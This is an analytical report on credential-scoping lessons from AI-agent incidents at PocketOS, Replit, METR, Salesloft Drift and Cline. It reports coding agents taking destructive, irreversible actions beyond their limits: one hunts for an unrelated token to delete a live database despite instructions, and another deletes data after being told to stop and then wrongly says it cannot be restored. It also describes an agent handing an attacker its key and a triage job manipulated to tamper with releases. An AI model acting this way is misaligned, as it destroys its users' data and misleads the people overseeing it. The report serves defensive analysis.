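PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for bookings and payments. Its coding agent deleted the company's live database on Friday 24 April 2026. Some listings give a later date, such as 27 April in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). But in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder, Jer Crane, calls 23 April the day before the incident and says the deletion happened on a Friday afternoon.

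According to Crane, the agent was the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and it was working on a routine task in a test environment. The failure unfolded as follows:

1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and chose to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.
2. It searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains.
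3. It sent Railway a single deletion request with the token. Railway accepted the request, which took nine seconds.
4. The volume held the live database as well as its backups. The newest copy that PocketOS could restore by itself was three months old.

The agent's instructions told it not to run destructive commands unless the user asked. When Crane later asked why it had run one anyway, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. This reply is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can produce a plausible explanation without any record of what led to its earlier output. The agent sent the deletion request despite its instructions, which is much stronger evidence that a written rule doesn't replace a refusal by the service.

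Crane wrote that every Railway token effectively had full control. Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, but admitted that the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. PocketOS had ended up with a token for its entire account.

Both were partly right. Railway's *Public API* lists account, workspace and project tokens, and a project token works in only one environment of one project. Each type limits where a token works, but not what it can do there. As the software-failure site The Daily WTF points out, a project token for changing domain settings in production can also delete production volumes. A token for the test environment would have stopped the deletion, but it couldn't have managed the live site's domains. Railway therefore offered Crane no token type that allowed only the intended work.

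Customers had two partial alternatives. The first was an OAuth login that Railway had introduced in January, with permissions that the user approves, but it was meant for outside applications (Railway, 2026). The second was to create a token from a member account with fewer rights, if one of Railway's roles suited the job. This was possible because tokens inherit the user's access to a workspace, as mariocodesforfun learned after asking for a read-only token on Railway's forum (*API Token Read Only Access*).

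Railway recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces a post of 27 April in which Crane confirms this. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. Before the recovery, rental companies spent Saturday morning serving customers whose bookings they couldn't find. Crane spent the day helping them reconstruct the records from Stripe payments, calendars and emails.

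A week after the incident, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that customers could undo a volume deletion made through the API within 48 hours, as they already could for deletions made on the website. This makes a mistaken deletion much less harmful if somebody notices it in time, but it doesn't narrow any token's access. Abdelwahab promised to reconsider how customers choose that access, and wrote that tokens should have scopes that match the task.

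According to Railway's API documentation, the API returns status code 200, which normally means success, even when it refuses an operation for lack of permission. The refusal appears in the body of the reply, so a customer who tests a key by checking only the status code would wrongly conclude that the operation had worked.

Replit, whose agent builds applications from a user's description, had a similar incident in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was using the agent to build an app when it deleted the database, according to his post of 18 July, which The Stack reproduces. SaaStr reports that the database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had told the agent to stop changing the code, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. According to Fortune (2025), the agent then said that nobody could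 restore the data, but Lemkin recovered it manually.

This agent could reach live data without a stray key because, as heise online's *Artificial intelligence* explains, Replit used the same database for previews, testing and production. An agent that builds an app has to create, change and remove test data, so a ban on deletion would have interfered with its ordinary work. Replit instead provided separate development and production databases and restricted the agent to the development one by default. Replit's *Production Databases* now describes the separate database for live data.

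PocketOS needed a token limited by operation, so that it could change domains but not delete anything. Lemkin needed a credential limited by where it could make changes, with full control of the test database and no ability to alter the live one. The bookkeeping job may need both limits. For example, the owner might let it add entries to this year's ledger but not delete anything or change earlier years.

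### A stolen key used for its ordinary purpose

A thief can sometimes misuse a key that carries no unusual permissions. In March 2026, someone stole a key from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The key was for running publicly available models, and over three weeks the thief used about $600,000 worth of credits, which the model developer had given METR for free (METR, 2026).

A METR researcher ran agents on a personally rented server and controlled them through a web app built largely with AI-written code. The app was supposed to require a Google login, but a flaw silently disabled it and left the app open to the internet for several days. An attacker asked an agent for its key and received it. The attacker also added a login credential to the server, so fixing the app alone might not have ended their access to the server.

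METR already separated its keys by sensitivity, which limited the damage. The researcher had no access to keys for unreleased models or for models without their usual safeguards, and METR believes that the attacker obtained no sensitive data. But a key without management or payment operations would not have protected the credits, because the attacker could spend them just by sending prompts, which incur metered charges.

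The loss was about $600,000 over 21 days, an average of about $28,600 a day. A daily limit of $5,000 would have kept the total to at most $105,000, but METR could not set a spending limit on this type of key at the time. A limit low enough to stop a thief quickly might also have stopped legitimate research, because METR runs evaluations that use many credits.

The same heavy use made the theft hard to notice. Staff were used to error messages about excessive requests, many of which were false alarms. Because the credits were free, there was also no large bill to alert them. METR has since added spending alerts where it can, begun monitoring for unusual key use and shortened the lifetime of its credentials. A credential broker would have kept the key out of the agent's answer, but the attacker could still have used the models through the open app.

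Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes three developers in Mexico whose usual monthly bill was about $180. After someone apparently stole their Google Cloud key in February, they owed about $82,000 for two days of use. The account comes from a Reddit post, so it is less reliable than METR's own investigation. But the developers' situation is closer to what the bookkeeping firm would face, since a small firm has no donated credits to cover the loss.

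### Read access that exposed other credentials

An attacker who has a key that can only read data may still be able to use it to get stronger keys. Salesloft Drift is an AI chat agent for sales teams. Customers connect it to services such as Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. According to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, advice to clients from the law firm McDermott, Salesloft confirmed that attackers had entered its development platform between March and June 2025 and stolen the OAuth tokens for these connections.

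*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's investigation of the attack. From 8 August until at least 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to export large amounts of customer data, which they then searched for AWS keys, passwords and tokens for the data service Snowflake. CyberScoop reported that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that may have been affected. The attackers used the agent's credentials directly and did not manipulate its model.

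A thief who searches for further credentials is doing the reach calculation. Cloudflare, one of the affected companies, found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen records of customer support cases. Customers may have included them when asking for help. Cloudflare replaced all 104 and saw no suspicious use of them, so this part of the attack apparently went no further.

Removing the ability to pay, manage users or delete data wouldn't have prevented the theft, because the attackers only needed to read data. They did delete the jobs that had run their searches, but the logs survived. Narrower read access could have helped more. If a company's Drift connection had covered contacts but not the text of support cases, the attackers couldn't have used it to read any tokens in those cases. Whether Drift could have worked with so little access depends on how each customer used it.

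Limits on where a credential works did hold in one part of the attack. The thieves also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They could access only the accounts at each company that somebody had connected to Drift.

The timing shows that some OAuth tokens offer little protection once stolen. According to The Record, the attackers exported Cloudflare's data between 12 and 17 August, well over a month after their access to Salesloft's development platform ended. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. OAuth allows short-lived tokens, but customers can't tell from the word "OAuth" in a product's description how long a stolen connection will work.

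METR had a near miss with read access in May 2026. It had accidentally made a tool for querying its evaluation data available through a public website. The tool was read-only and normally returned only public data, but a bug could expose unpublished results, including some sensitive ones that staff had put in the wrong database. An independent researcher reported the flaw, and METR found no sign that attackers had used it. A read-only key at the bookkeeping firm could likewise expose any sensitive information that someone has pasted into the records.

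### A restricted job that influenced a stronger one

Cline, which makes an open-source coding agent, gave an automated job only modest permissions and still lost control of a release. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives the company's account. Cline set up the job in December 2025 to have Claude sort users' problem reports on GitHub. The job could read the project's code and edit reports, but it couldn't change the code. However, anyone on GitHub could submit a report, and the model could run commands on the machine running the job.

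The weakness was a temporary storage area that the sorting job shared with Cline's nightly release job. An attacker who manipulated the model could leave altered files there, which the release job would later load while it held the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline's software. GitHub correctly enforced the sorting job's narrow permissions, but the attack didn't need to exceed them.

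The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026. Cline didn't act until Khan made it public on 9 February, then removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes. Staff then tried to replace the publishing credentials but deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes Cline's command-line program. The page they used to check their work showed no active tokens, although the exposed one still worked.

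Eight days later, someone used that token to publish an unauthorised version of the program. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a public security advisory, also records this release, which installed the agent OpenClaw on users' machines without their consent. OpenClaw is legitimate software, and Cline found no malicious code in the release. The version was available for about eight hours.

The reach calculation therefore has to include indirect influence as well as keys. Suppose the bookkeeping job can't pay anyone, but it saves a list of bills in a folder, and a separate program pays them every morning. If that program doesn't check the list, a manipulated bookkeeping job can determine who gets paid. The owner would have to treat write access to the folder as permission to make payments, or have the program check each bill against records the job can't change.

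Cline has since stopped using shared storage in jobs that handle publishing credentials, and it publishes through npm without long-lived tokens. It also tests revoked credentials directly instead of relying on a management page. As part of the fix, Cline removed the AI job that sorted reports. Any replacement will be read-only and unable to run commands, so it won't be able to do everything the old job did.

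### What narrower keys would have changed

Neither database deletion was a management or payment operation in the sense used here, so a key that excluded only those two kinds would have permitted both. In the comparison below, a properly made work key therefore also excludes *destructive operations* unless the task requires them. These are operations that delete or overwrite data the user can't readily restore.

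The table shows the likely effect if every key within the job's access had lacked all three kinds of operation.

| Case | How the harm happened | Effect of the narrower keys | Other measures that would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | The agent found a token and deleted a volume | Prevented | No stray token; an undo period; backups elsewhere |
| Replit | The agent deleted live data from a shared database | Prevented, but some development work would have stopped too | Separate databases |
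| METR | A thief sent prompts with a stolen key | Not affected | A spending limit; a key the agent couldn't reveal |
| Salesloft Drift | Attackers read customer data with stolen tokens | Not affected, except that the attackers couldn't have deleted their search jobs | Narrower read access; no keys in support cases |
| Cline | A restricted job could influence the release job | Not affected | Separate storage; short-lived publishing credentials |

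PocketOS counts as "prevented" only if every key the agent could reach was narrow. Giving the coding agent a narrow key would not have helped while the domain token was still in a file it could read. The agent went looking for a token when it ran into an obstacle, so a refusal might also have led it to search for another one.

The Replit entry is less certain. An agent without deletion rights could still have damaged the database by overwriting names or email addresses, unless it was also barred from making those changes, which would have made it nearly useless for building the app. Giving the agent a separate database from the live one avoids this problem, but a person or another program then has to move finished changes into the live one.

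None of the five cases involved a model-driven job that started an unauthorised payment or used its key to create another key with more permissions. The cases are therefore more direct evidence for removing destructive permissions and stray keys than for using separate keys for payments and management. The lack of unauthorised payments doesn't show that they are unlikely, because many firms may never have given an agent access to their bank accounts.

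The cases also suggest that narrow keys work best alongside measures that limit damage afterwards. Railway's undo period would have reduced the loss of the PocketOS database to a short interruption, even with the same overly broad token, but it would not have helped Drift's customers, because nobody can take back data that an attacker has copied.

### Why published incidents can't give a rate

The rate at which agents misuse credentials is unknown because nobody has the number of incidents or the number of jobs that could have had one over the same period. Five incidents would be a rate of 0.5% among a thousand jobs, but 0.0005% among a million.

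Many incidents never become widely known. On Railway's support forum, a user called siriuswitje complained that an AI agent had replaced a data volume. The user's website was down for at least three days. The PocketOS deletion reached newspapers and incident databases partly because its founder wrote a long, angry post that named well-known companies. A firm that recovers from a similar loss using a backup has little reason to tell anyone.

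Incident databases have the same selection bias. The AI Incident Database lists the Replit deletion as incident 1152 with five reports, a count that reflects press coverage more than how common such deletions are. The OECD's list includes an AI-generated summary of the PocketOS case that describes the database and all backups as lost, although Railway recovered the data. A researcher who counted entries without checking the first-hand accounts could get dates and outcomes wrong.

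First-hand accounts have biases. Crane had contacted lawyers by the time the account appeared, and Railway had a reputation to protect. METR showed its text to some of the AI companies it works with before publication and made minor wording changes. These interests matter less where opposing parties agree. Crane and Railway disagreed about which tokens were available, but both report that the agent found a stored token and used it to delete the volume.

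Surveys don't solve the problem either. Suppose, for illustration, that 27% of companies really had an incident from an over-privileged non-human identity within a year. If a company has *n* such identities and each independently has a probability *p* of causing an incident, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For this to equal 27%, *p* would have to be about 3.1% if a company had 10 identities and about 0.03% if it had 1,000, so the same survey result is compatible with risks that differ a hundredfold. The 1Password survey didn't ask respondents to limit their answers to one year, and several of them may have worked for the same company.

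Published incidents also leave out the cases where restricted keys worked. When a service refuses a payment because a work key doesn't permit it, the service logs the attempt, but there is no incident to report. Published incidents therefore can't show whether firms with narrow keys suffer less harm than firms with broad ones. A useful comparison would follow both groups for the same number of job-months and count attempted forbidden operations, completed forbidden operations and legitimate tasks that failed. Service providers could collect most of this from their logs, which already record the key used for each request and whether the request was refused.
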